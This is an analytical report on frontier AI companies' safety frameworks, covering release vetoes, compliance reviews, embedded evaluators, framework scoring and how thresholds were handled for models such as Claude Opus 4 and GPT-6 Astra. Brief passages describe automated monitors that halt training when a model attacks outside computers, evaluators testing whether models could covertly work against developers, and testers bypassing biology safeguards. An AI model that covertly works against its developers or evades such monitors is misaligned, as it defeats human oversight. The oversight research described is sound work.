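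Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a director who wanted to stop a launch could point to a requirement the company had failed to meet. Anthropic dropped its fixed rule in February 2026, so a director must now persuade others that the launch is unwise.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate governance body must approve the response plan. Google named three possible bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.) A governance body must also find the safety case adequate before general release.

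On paper, a council can block a release by withholding its approval. But Google left open which council would handle a given model, and the framework does not specify whether DeepMind's chief executive can overrule a council. Council members also work for the company whose product they are judging.

Anthropic and Google made different commitments about telling governments. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed protections above the second safety level. Google said it would aim to share information with the authorities if a model at a critical level posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic's promise applied even when the safeguards worked, so officials would have heard about more models, and earlier.

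### Five other companies

The table describes frameworks from 2025, except for Meta's entry on outside reporting, which comes from the current version of its framework. Meta and xAI have since revised their frameworks and may have changed the other arrangements.

| Company | Who assesses | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule them | Who outside is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not specified | The public, through results that Meta may redact; authorities "as appropriate" on internal use |
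| Microsoft | Company staff and subject experts | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The board has general oversight | The public, through the model's risk rating and relevant test results |
| Amazon | The evaluation team | Senior leadership | Not specified | The public, through documents published at launch |
| xAI | A "risk owner" for each main danger | Not specified | Not specified | Law enforcement, if xAI learns of an imminent and serious threat |
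| G42 | Company staff | A governance board of four senior officers | Not specified | An outside compliance reviewer |

At Amazon, a report that a model has exceeded a threshold goes to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers, and the senior vice president whose team built the model. The senior vice president knows the model well and can order repairs, but also has the most to lose from a delay.

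G42's arrangement differs most from the others. Its governance board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. None of these jobs involves selling models, so the board is less exposed to commercial pressure than a group of general executives. But its members are still employees whose superiors presumably care about sales.

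### Alarms during training

A panel that reads reports is too slow to respond when a model starts attacking another company's computers during a training run. In August 2026, OpenAI described a faster process for such cases. Automated monitors watch the model's activity and pass anything suspicious to other automated systems, which examine the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the work.

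OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that a central system can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If each step took the full time allowed, a little over an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the halt. That is quick for a committee, but a model might finish an attack in much less time.

Staff who receive an inconclusive alarm are expected to order a pause themselves, whereas in the release chain an inconclusive Capabilities Report goes to the chief executive, who may decide to launch. OpenAI can delegate the decision to pause because a paused run can usually resume, while cancelling a launch costs more and attracts more attention.

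Training may also get its own approval stage. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would then face the same choice of whether an executive or a more independent body should judge if the documentation is good enough.

### Whether anyone else can block a release

Several frameworks let someone other than the chief executive stop a launch. OpenAI's board can reverse a launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could apparently withhold approval under version 2.2 of the company's policy, and a council at Google and the governance board at G42 can also withhold it. None of the frameworks discussed here gives a veto to anyone outside the company and its governing bodies.

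It matters a great deal whether a body must approve a release or can only reverse one. A Google model stays unreleased if the council never meets, whereas an OpenAI model can still go out on the chief executive's authority if the board committee never meets. Requiring approval therefore works even when the body's members are busy or reluctant to start a fight. If they can only reverse a release, they have to notice the problem and overrule their own chief executive.

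In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about a particular release, and the board has changed since. But it showed that a board's legal authority over a chief executive may have little effect if employees and investors side with the executive. Reversing a single launch would provoke less resistance than dismissing a chief executive, so a board may find it easier to do.

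### The case for leaving it to the chief executive

Speed is the most obvious reason. OpenAI says it can now develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and a board that meets every few months could not review them all before launch. Urgent risks also need quick decisions. OpenAI lets staff ask the panel to fast-track a report when a severe risk develops rapidly, and the panel's chair can go straight to the chief executive.

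At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on deployment and is also responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework. The chief executive can therefore refuse to deploy a model and also fund a better filter or move engineers from another project to fix it. A safety panel with a veto but no budget can only reject the model until someone else fixes it.

Another reason to have one named person accept the risk is accountability, because the board, the courts and the public then know whom to blame, whereas four committees that approve a release can each blame the others. This argument is weaker the less outsiders know about the decision. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning, with redactions where necessary. It does not specifically promise to publish the panel's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that the chief executive had rejected it.

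### The case for a veto

The main argument for a veto is that a late launch loses the company revenue and perhaps its lead, but if a launch helps someone cause an epidemic, most of the victims will have nothing to do with the company. Even an honest chief executive may interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that suits the business, and the thresholds leave a lot open to interpretation.

A body responsible only for safety has the opposite bias. Nobody will blame it for delaying a model that might have sped up medical research, so it has little reason to approve a release it has doubts about. There is still a case for giving it a veto, but this bias is a reason to limit that veto. For example, a company could let an independent body block a release only if the safeguards had failed a test the company chose in advance.

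Extra approvers also add little protection if they all rely on the same report. Suppose the evaluation team misses a real danger one time in five. If the panel, the chief executive and the board committee all rely on that team's report, they will also miss the danger one time in five. If a second team tested the model separately, with the same error rate and unrelated mistakes, both teams would miss the danger only one time in 25. In practice the gain would be smaller, because testers use similar methods and make some of the same mistakes. Even so, a company that can add only one more check would often do better to add a second set of tests than another approver.

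A less burdensome reform would leave the decision with the chief executive, but require one who rejected the safety panel's advice to give the board written reasons and then wait a few days before launching. This would close the gap in OpenAI's chain while adding almost no work or delay in ordinary cases. It would make no difference if the directors agreed with the chief executive.

### Third-party compliance reviews

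A company can also ask an outsider to check whether it has followed its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such a review might work. The reviewer could be an accounting firm, an evaluation organisation such as METR, a law firm, or a combination. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission reviews when the paper appeared.

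The paper's case rests partly on research from other industries. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A good review would also reassure competitors who suspect the company of cutting corners. Developers have less reason to rush when they believe their rivals are testing properly.

A review takes considerable time and money. Managers have to negotiate the terms, staff have to sit for interviews, and lawyers have to supervise what the reviewer sees. Fees rise with the hours spent, so a review is more expensive when records are scattered across departments. Some of the work and expense is the same however narrow the review is, which burdens small developers most.

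Security is a more serious worry, because a reviewer may see details that would help someone steal a model's weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure is evidence that outside access is risky, but it covers third parties in general, so it doesn't measure the risk from reviewers. Companies can reduce the danger by logging which files a reviewer opens, keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room, and vetting reviewers as they would vet new employees. A review may also uncover security weaknesses that the company had missed.

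A mistaken review can damage the company's reputation by finding a breach that did not happen, or give the public false confidence by missing one that did. Employees may censor themselves in interviews, which makes a missed breach more likely.

The paper offers a modest, a middling and a thorough version of each part of the review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
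| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an evaluation firm | The same, with subject experts |
| Evidence | How the company says it governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also operations and technical systems |
| Result made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a failure | No delay to any action | Delay to some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay to some actions until key areas comply |
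| Timing | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would barely constrain a release. The reviewer would read mostly what the company had written about itself, the public would learn only that a review had taken place, and the company could release the model without waiting for the result. Even the comprehensive version happens only once a year, so a company that launches a model every two months could release five or six between reviews. The possibility of delays to later launches would still give it a reason to comply throughout the year.

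A compliance review is also limited by the frameworks themselves. The reviewer checks only whether the company kept its rules, and judging whether those rules are any good is left to what the paper calls an adequacy review. The more discretion a company reserves for its leaders, the fewer breaches a compliance reviewer can find. For example, if OpenAI's panel advised against a launch and the chief executive accepted the risk anyway, the reviewer would have to report that everyone had followed the Preparedness Framework, because it gives the chief executive that choice.

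### Staff who raise concerns

Employees often know about a breach long before any reviewer does. Any OpenAI employee can use an internal policy to raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company implements it. OpenAI promises to investigate and, if it confirms the report, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action." Microsoft offers anonymity and protection from retaliation to employees who report concerns.

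Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer also approved deployments, so an employee might have been reporting a decision to one of the people who had made it. Anthropic therefore sent complaints about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. An internal channel needs an alternative route like this because the most important complaints will be about the most senior people.

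Contractors and former employees may have less whistleblower protection than current employees, even though companies often use outside specialists to attack their models and people may feel free to talk only after they leave. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by California's governor recommended that the state extend its protections to both groups, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

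### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

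Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders could examine it and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

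Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR may then describe the kind of material removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Because an excessive cut would embarrass Anthropic, this right to comment probably protects METR better than a general promise of independence would.

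METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's system has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the bottom tier. The specialist evaluator for a biological weapons threshold therefore has the weakest right to publish, although METR could presumably raise the same concerns.

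Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replied that banks get teams with decades of established procedure, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could follow one release from the first test to the final decision, which is the most important thing to check under a do-not-deploy condition.

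OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
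- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish its findings.

Depending on the assignment, these evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use. They may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to the staff responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements, so it may still fulfill the pledge.

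An evaluator with a fixed assignment answers the question the company has agreed to, but one with an employee's access can come across a problem nobody thought to ask about, such as a Safeguards Report that changed after a launch date was set. None of OpenAI's four assignments, as described, covers how the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive reach a decision.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, so that the developers will keep working with them. The governor's panel recommended that California license auditors and consider having state officials assign them to companies. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report with less worry about losing the next contract.

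Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a release. The evaluators can tell the public that a company ignored its own evidence, and if they publish before a launch, the chief executive will have to answer them.

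## How well signatories kept the promise

Outsiders can most easily check the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and by December 2025 METR had found frameworks from twelve of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still listed the same twelve in a version completed after February 2026.

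The other eight are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Stelling and colleagues name only six, omitting IBM and Samsung, but neither is among the twelve companies whose frameworks they scored. All three Chinese signatories are in this group, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes, but that paper takes its count from an outside source, so it adds little independent confirmation. It also cites a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk test results.

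Some of the eight signatories without frameworks could argue that the commitments don't yet cover their models, but Naver and Magic published frameworks even though their models also trail the leading ones. The lack of a framework matters most for companies that release open weights, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai.

### From a signature to a written condition

A company can meet the publication deadline with a framework that has no do-not-deploy condition. METR checked each framework for nine elements, including conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, and quoted the passages it relied on. The last sentence of paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers both kinds of halt, so the bottom row of this table most closely matches what the companies promised.

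| Step, as of December 2025 | Companies | Share of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | 100% |
| Published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| Wrote a condition for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Wrote conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 | 30% |

The six are Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic dropped its fixed rule in February 2026, leaving five, and Meta's rule on development is less clear than it was.

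The other elements were more common when they were less burdensome for companies. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A halting condition depends on those tests, because a company that tests its model half-heartedly may never find out that the model has crossed a threshold.

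METR aimed to describe the frameworks rather than grade them. It counts a company that wrote one sentence about pausing the same as one that wrote a page of detailed procedure, and its count doesn't distinguish firm promises from hedged ones.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling, Murray and their co-authors tried to measure that difference by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They did the study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI.

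Each score runs from 0 percent, for a subject the company doesn't mention, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment. A company that writes "we may consider" pausing scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the results. The four areas count equally towards the total, but within each area the team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be.

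The overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI was second with 33 percent, followed by G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google with 20. The team also calculated what a company would score if it matched its best-performing peer on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54 percent.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
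|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The typical company scored about equally badly in every area, so the top score in each area is more informative than the median. The top score was highest in governance, probably because companies can borrow board committees and audits from banks and other established industries. It was lowest in risk analysis, where no company stated a maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none could show in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk below such a limit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt good governance practices that already exist, while good methods of risk analysis for AI may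 still have to be invented.

Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since partly addressed the second gap by letting its embedded evaluators publish without its approval.

The totals are low partly because the team chose criteria that describe an ideal. It acknowledges that AI risk management is young compared with industries with decades of practice. A score of 18 percent is a share of that ideal, not of what a company could reasonably do today, and it is about a third of the peer ceiling of 54 percent.

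The study also leaves out the eight signatories that published nothing. If each scored zero, the median for all twenty would be between 10 and 11 percent instead of 18 percent.

### How much depends on the weights

The weights matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use these scores to judge do-not-deploy conditions. The criterion on halting carries 20 percent of a subsection that makes up 65 percent of one area, and that area makes up 25 percent of the total:

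> 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or 3.25 percent of the overall score

A company with a perfect halting rule would thus score only 3.25 points more than the same company with no rule. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the unconditional promise to pause that the company later removed. Anthropic scored 50 percent on halting, so even a fall to zero would lower its total of 34 points by only about 1.6. The overall score summarizes reasonably well how fully a company describes its risk management, but it is nearly useless for telling whether the company has promised to hold back a model.

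Small changes to the scoring can also reorder the companies. If Google had received 50 percent for its halting rule instead of 10, it would have overtaken Meta. If governance did not count, OpenAI would move ahead of Anthropic, and G42 would fall from third to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's rank, but readers can check the published reasons for each score.

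### Why a clause can be present and still score 10 percent

The scores for the halting criterion alone are more useful. This table sets them beside METR's findings.

| Company | METR: condition for halting deployment | METR: condition for halting development | Stelling and colleagues: score for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Meta, 2025 version | Yes | Yes | 50% |
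| xAI | Yes | No | 50% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 25% |
| Magic | No | Yes | 25% |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | 25% |
| Google, version 3.0 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | 0% |

Google is the clearest example of the difference. METR credits the company with both halting conditions and quotes the same clause for each. Under that clause, when a model has reached one of Google's critical levels for misuse, Google will deem the risk acceptable for further development or deployment "if, for example", it judges that its safeguards have brought the risk of severe harm to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". This implies that Google should not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable, so it is fair to count the clause as a condition.

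Predicting what Google would do from the clause is much harder. Suppose a model can help people make a known biological weapon, and Google's safeguards reduce the success rate of attacks from 50 percent to 10 percent. One reviewer might consider this appropriate because the model could also speed up vaccine research, while another might consider a 10 percent success rate far too high. The clause doesn't settle their disagreement, because it sets no threshold for "appropriate" and the words "for example" allow for other reasons to accept the risk. Google could therefore comply whether or not it released the model.

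On Stelling and colleagues' scale, 10 percent means that a company has barely acknowledged a subject. That seems harsh for Google, which also requires a governance body to approve the safety case before external deployment. But the approval depends on another undefined standard, because Google considers a safety case adequate if it shows that the added likelihood of severe harm has fallen to "an acceptable level".

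METR checked whether a company had written down a condition, while the SaferAI team assessed how firm and complete the condition was. A condition too vague to show when it applies still satisfies the Seoul commitments' requirement to have a process, but it gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

A clause can also be predictable without being strict. xAI's earlier limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted queries was weak, but anyone who knew the test result could apply it. Stelling and colleagues report that no company specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit unless they treated it as a measure of something else.

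Some of the halting scores are puzzling too. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" when it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, and received 25 percent. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", and received 50 percent. The difference may be because the criterion also gives credit for a procedure for withdrawing a released model, which Microsoft's sentence doesn't mention. Still, a reader who cares mainly about firm promises would probably score Microsoft higher. The study acknowledges that reasonable evaluators could disagree about individual scores.

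### Grades that go beyond the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its AI Safety Index covers 33 indicators in six domains, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the Winter 2025 edition, from December 2025, the institute graded eight companies. The highest overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers keeping control of AI systems at least as capable as people.

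The index and the SaferAI study both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but neither rates any company well. The index places Google above Meta, as does AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, which gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5. The SaferAI study places Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring after release. The broader scorecards also consider safety research and the reports that companies publish about individual models.

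An index this broad helps compare how seriously companies take safety overall, but it is less useful for judging whether they kept the Seoul promise, because a company can earn credit for good research while its rules for releasing models stay vague. The index also covers companies that never signed the commitments, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Weaker wording without reasons

The preamble of the Seoul commitments lets companies change their approaches if they publish the updates and the reasons for them. Google and xAI revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, so SaferAI could compare the old and new wording.

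Between February and September 2025, Google replaced several specific commitments with more general ones. Version 2.0 of its framework described one level of ability in AI research as substantially speeding up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google had also said it would update its safety cases through further testing and revised threat models, but now says it may update them if monitoring makes this necessary. Version 2.0 named three councils as possible approvers, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function".

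xAI's changes between its February draft and its August version went in the same direction. It had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it might give vetted outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Its promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it may do so.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Google announced its revision in a post entitled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", and a company can simplify its published text while improving its internal practices. But if it gives no reason for loosening a particular promise, it falls short of the preamble's rule on explaining changes, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or wants more leeway. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was a much larger retreat, and the company explained it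 at length. It therefore followed that rule while abandoning the firm commitment that paragraph IV requires.

### Complaints about compliance

The best-known complaint under the Seoul commitments concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking the commitments by letting the public use the model before they could read about the tests.

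Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google had described the March version as experimental.

The purpose of the commitments supports the complaint better than their wording does. Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deployment, and paragraph VII requires it to publish how it is carrying out the commitments. Neither sets a deadline for publishing a particular model's results. Google's answer is therefore a reasonable defense of its testing, but it doesn't address the complaint about timing. Calling a release experimental doesn't help much, because the risk of misuse depends on who can use a model and what it can do for them. However, the Seoul text doesn't define "deploy", so it doesn't settle whether an experimental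 release counts.

This dispute was over evidence that the public should have had sooner, which is typical of the breaches that outsiders can see. Nobody showed that Google had judged the model too dangerous and released it anyway.

xAI's case is simpler because the company had made a more specific promise. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The model's scores on cyber tests also exceeded limits in xAI's February draft. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits. A draft doesn't bind a company in the way a finished policy does, but the episode shows why it matters when a company finishes writing its rules.

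### What a graded document leaves out

The SaferAI team scored companies only on their frameworks. It ignored model cards and research papers because these may describe something a company did only once. This made the comparison fairer to small companies that publish little, but the scores became a weaker measure of what companies actually do. A careful company with a thin framework can score worse than a careless company with a well-written one.

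The criteria also give more credit for having a rule than for the rule's quality. A company can define its thresholds precisely but set them so high that no dangerous model would reach them, or promise an outside audit but hire an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, which the study treats as the leading five. Perhaps the leaders could learn from these companies, but companies far from the frontier may find it easiest to write ambitious rules because they don't expect to need them soon. A company's framework also doesn't show whether it would keep a promise to pause.

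Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better for helping a company learn than for letting outsiders hold it to account. This conclusion is persuasive as a judgement of the frameworks' texts.

### Whether Seoul caused the frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused them. Nine of the other seventeen signatories have published one since. The summit therefore directly caused at most nine frameworks, and none if all nine companies would have published anyway.

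The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft also published theirs in the first ten days of the month. xAI released a draft in February but didn't finish its framework until August.

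The main alternative explanation is that companies were preparing for approaching laws. In January 2025, a California senator introduced the bill that became Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI that July. Companies could anticipate these rules, but a company that cared only about the law had little reason to publish in early February, when California's bill was a month old and the European code was unfinished. The law better explains why companies have kept and updated their frameworks since then. It is not a wholly separate cause, however, because lawmakers drew on the frameworks that companies had already written.

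Comparing signatories with companies that never signed gives limited evidence of whether signing made a difference. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework, which fits the idea that it did, but companies that were already willing to publish were probably more willing to sign. Signing was also neither sufficient nor necessary for publishing a framework. The three Chinese signatories did not publish one, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit outside the commitments, released a detailed framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, that framework has "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release.

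The Seoul commitments probably led several companies to publish frameworks months earlier than they otherwise would have, and may be the reason a few published at all. They had less influence on what the companies wrote. In METR's December 2025 review, all three companies whose frameworks predated Seoul had conditions for halting both deployment and development, as the Seoul commitments require. Of the nine companies that started writing after signing, only G42, Meta and Microsoft had both.

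## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, three months after the Paris deadline. The model came close enough to one of these thresholds for Anthropic to act on it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as people with only the internet.

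Anthropic applied its third-level protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers for weapons content, and limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. British and American government institutes tested the model before launch, but Anthropic decided which level applied.

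Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier for the company to meet, as it then did. The change did not affect the classifiers, which provide most of the protection against the misuse that the threshold describes.

### Two more releases in 2025

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold below its first critical level for cyberattack. A model reaches the critical level if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level but that a successor might within months, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. At the alert threshold, Google's framework requires an approved response plan but does not require the company to hold the model back, so the release was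 within the rules. The public was already using the model when Google reported the result, and outsiders could not check whether the plan came before the release.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, on 17 July 2025. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The safeguards were refusal training, a two-stage monitor that checked conversations for dangerous biology, and bans for users who persisted. Before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses that let it bypass these safeguards, and OpenAI said it had fixed those weaknesses.

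Neither company had to delay its model noticeably. OpenAI had prepared in June 2025 when, by its own later account, it described the steps it was taking because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. It did the same for cyberattack in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that category. In each case the threshold led the company to add safeguards, and because these were ready, the rule against deployment did not prevent a release.

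### Claude Mythos Preview and Meta's Muse

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first, and did not offer it to the public. These organisations could confirm the model's ability by using it to look for flaws.

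Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. By then the policy had no fixed release rule, and earlier versions had no cyber threshold that would have blocked a release. Someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted what Anthropic would do with this model.

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Those concerns could fall under almost any part of Meta's framework, or none of it, so it is unclear whether Meta had rated the model High or Critical.

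### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the fullest public test of a do-not-deploy condition so far, because OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the company's highest threshold and had to decide what to do.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stronger security controls |
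| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began a broad release, with the most advanced cyber functions reserved for selected testers |

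OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. It also told the US government that it planned to delay Astra's release. A White House official said the company had done so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that by 10 August OpenAI had said it would eventually release the model. OpenAI did not finish assessing how dangerous Astra was until three weeks later. So from early on, OpenAI was deciding when and with what protections to release Astra, and it does not seem to have seriously considered withholding it altogether.

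It is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, described the two-week pause as a response that followed the incident. Reaching the threshold and the breach were both reasons for the same controls, and OpenAI might have imposed some of them without any framework.

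The length of the delay is also uncertain. OpenAI had not previously announced a release date, and on 1 September it said only that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Fortune, 2026).

### The evidence for a Critical rating

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical in cyberattack if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

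OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. But Astra had probably seen some of those flaws in training, which made the result inconclusive. In one task, it failed with the flaw the testers had given it, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unreported flaws in the process.

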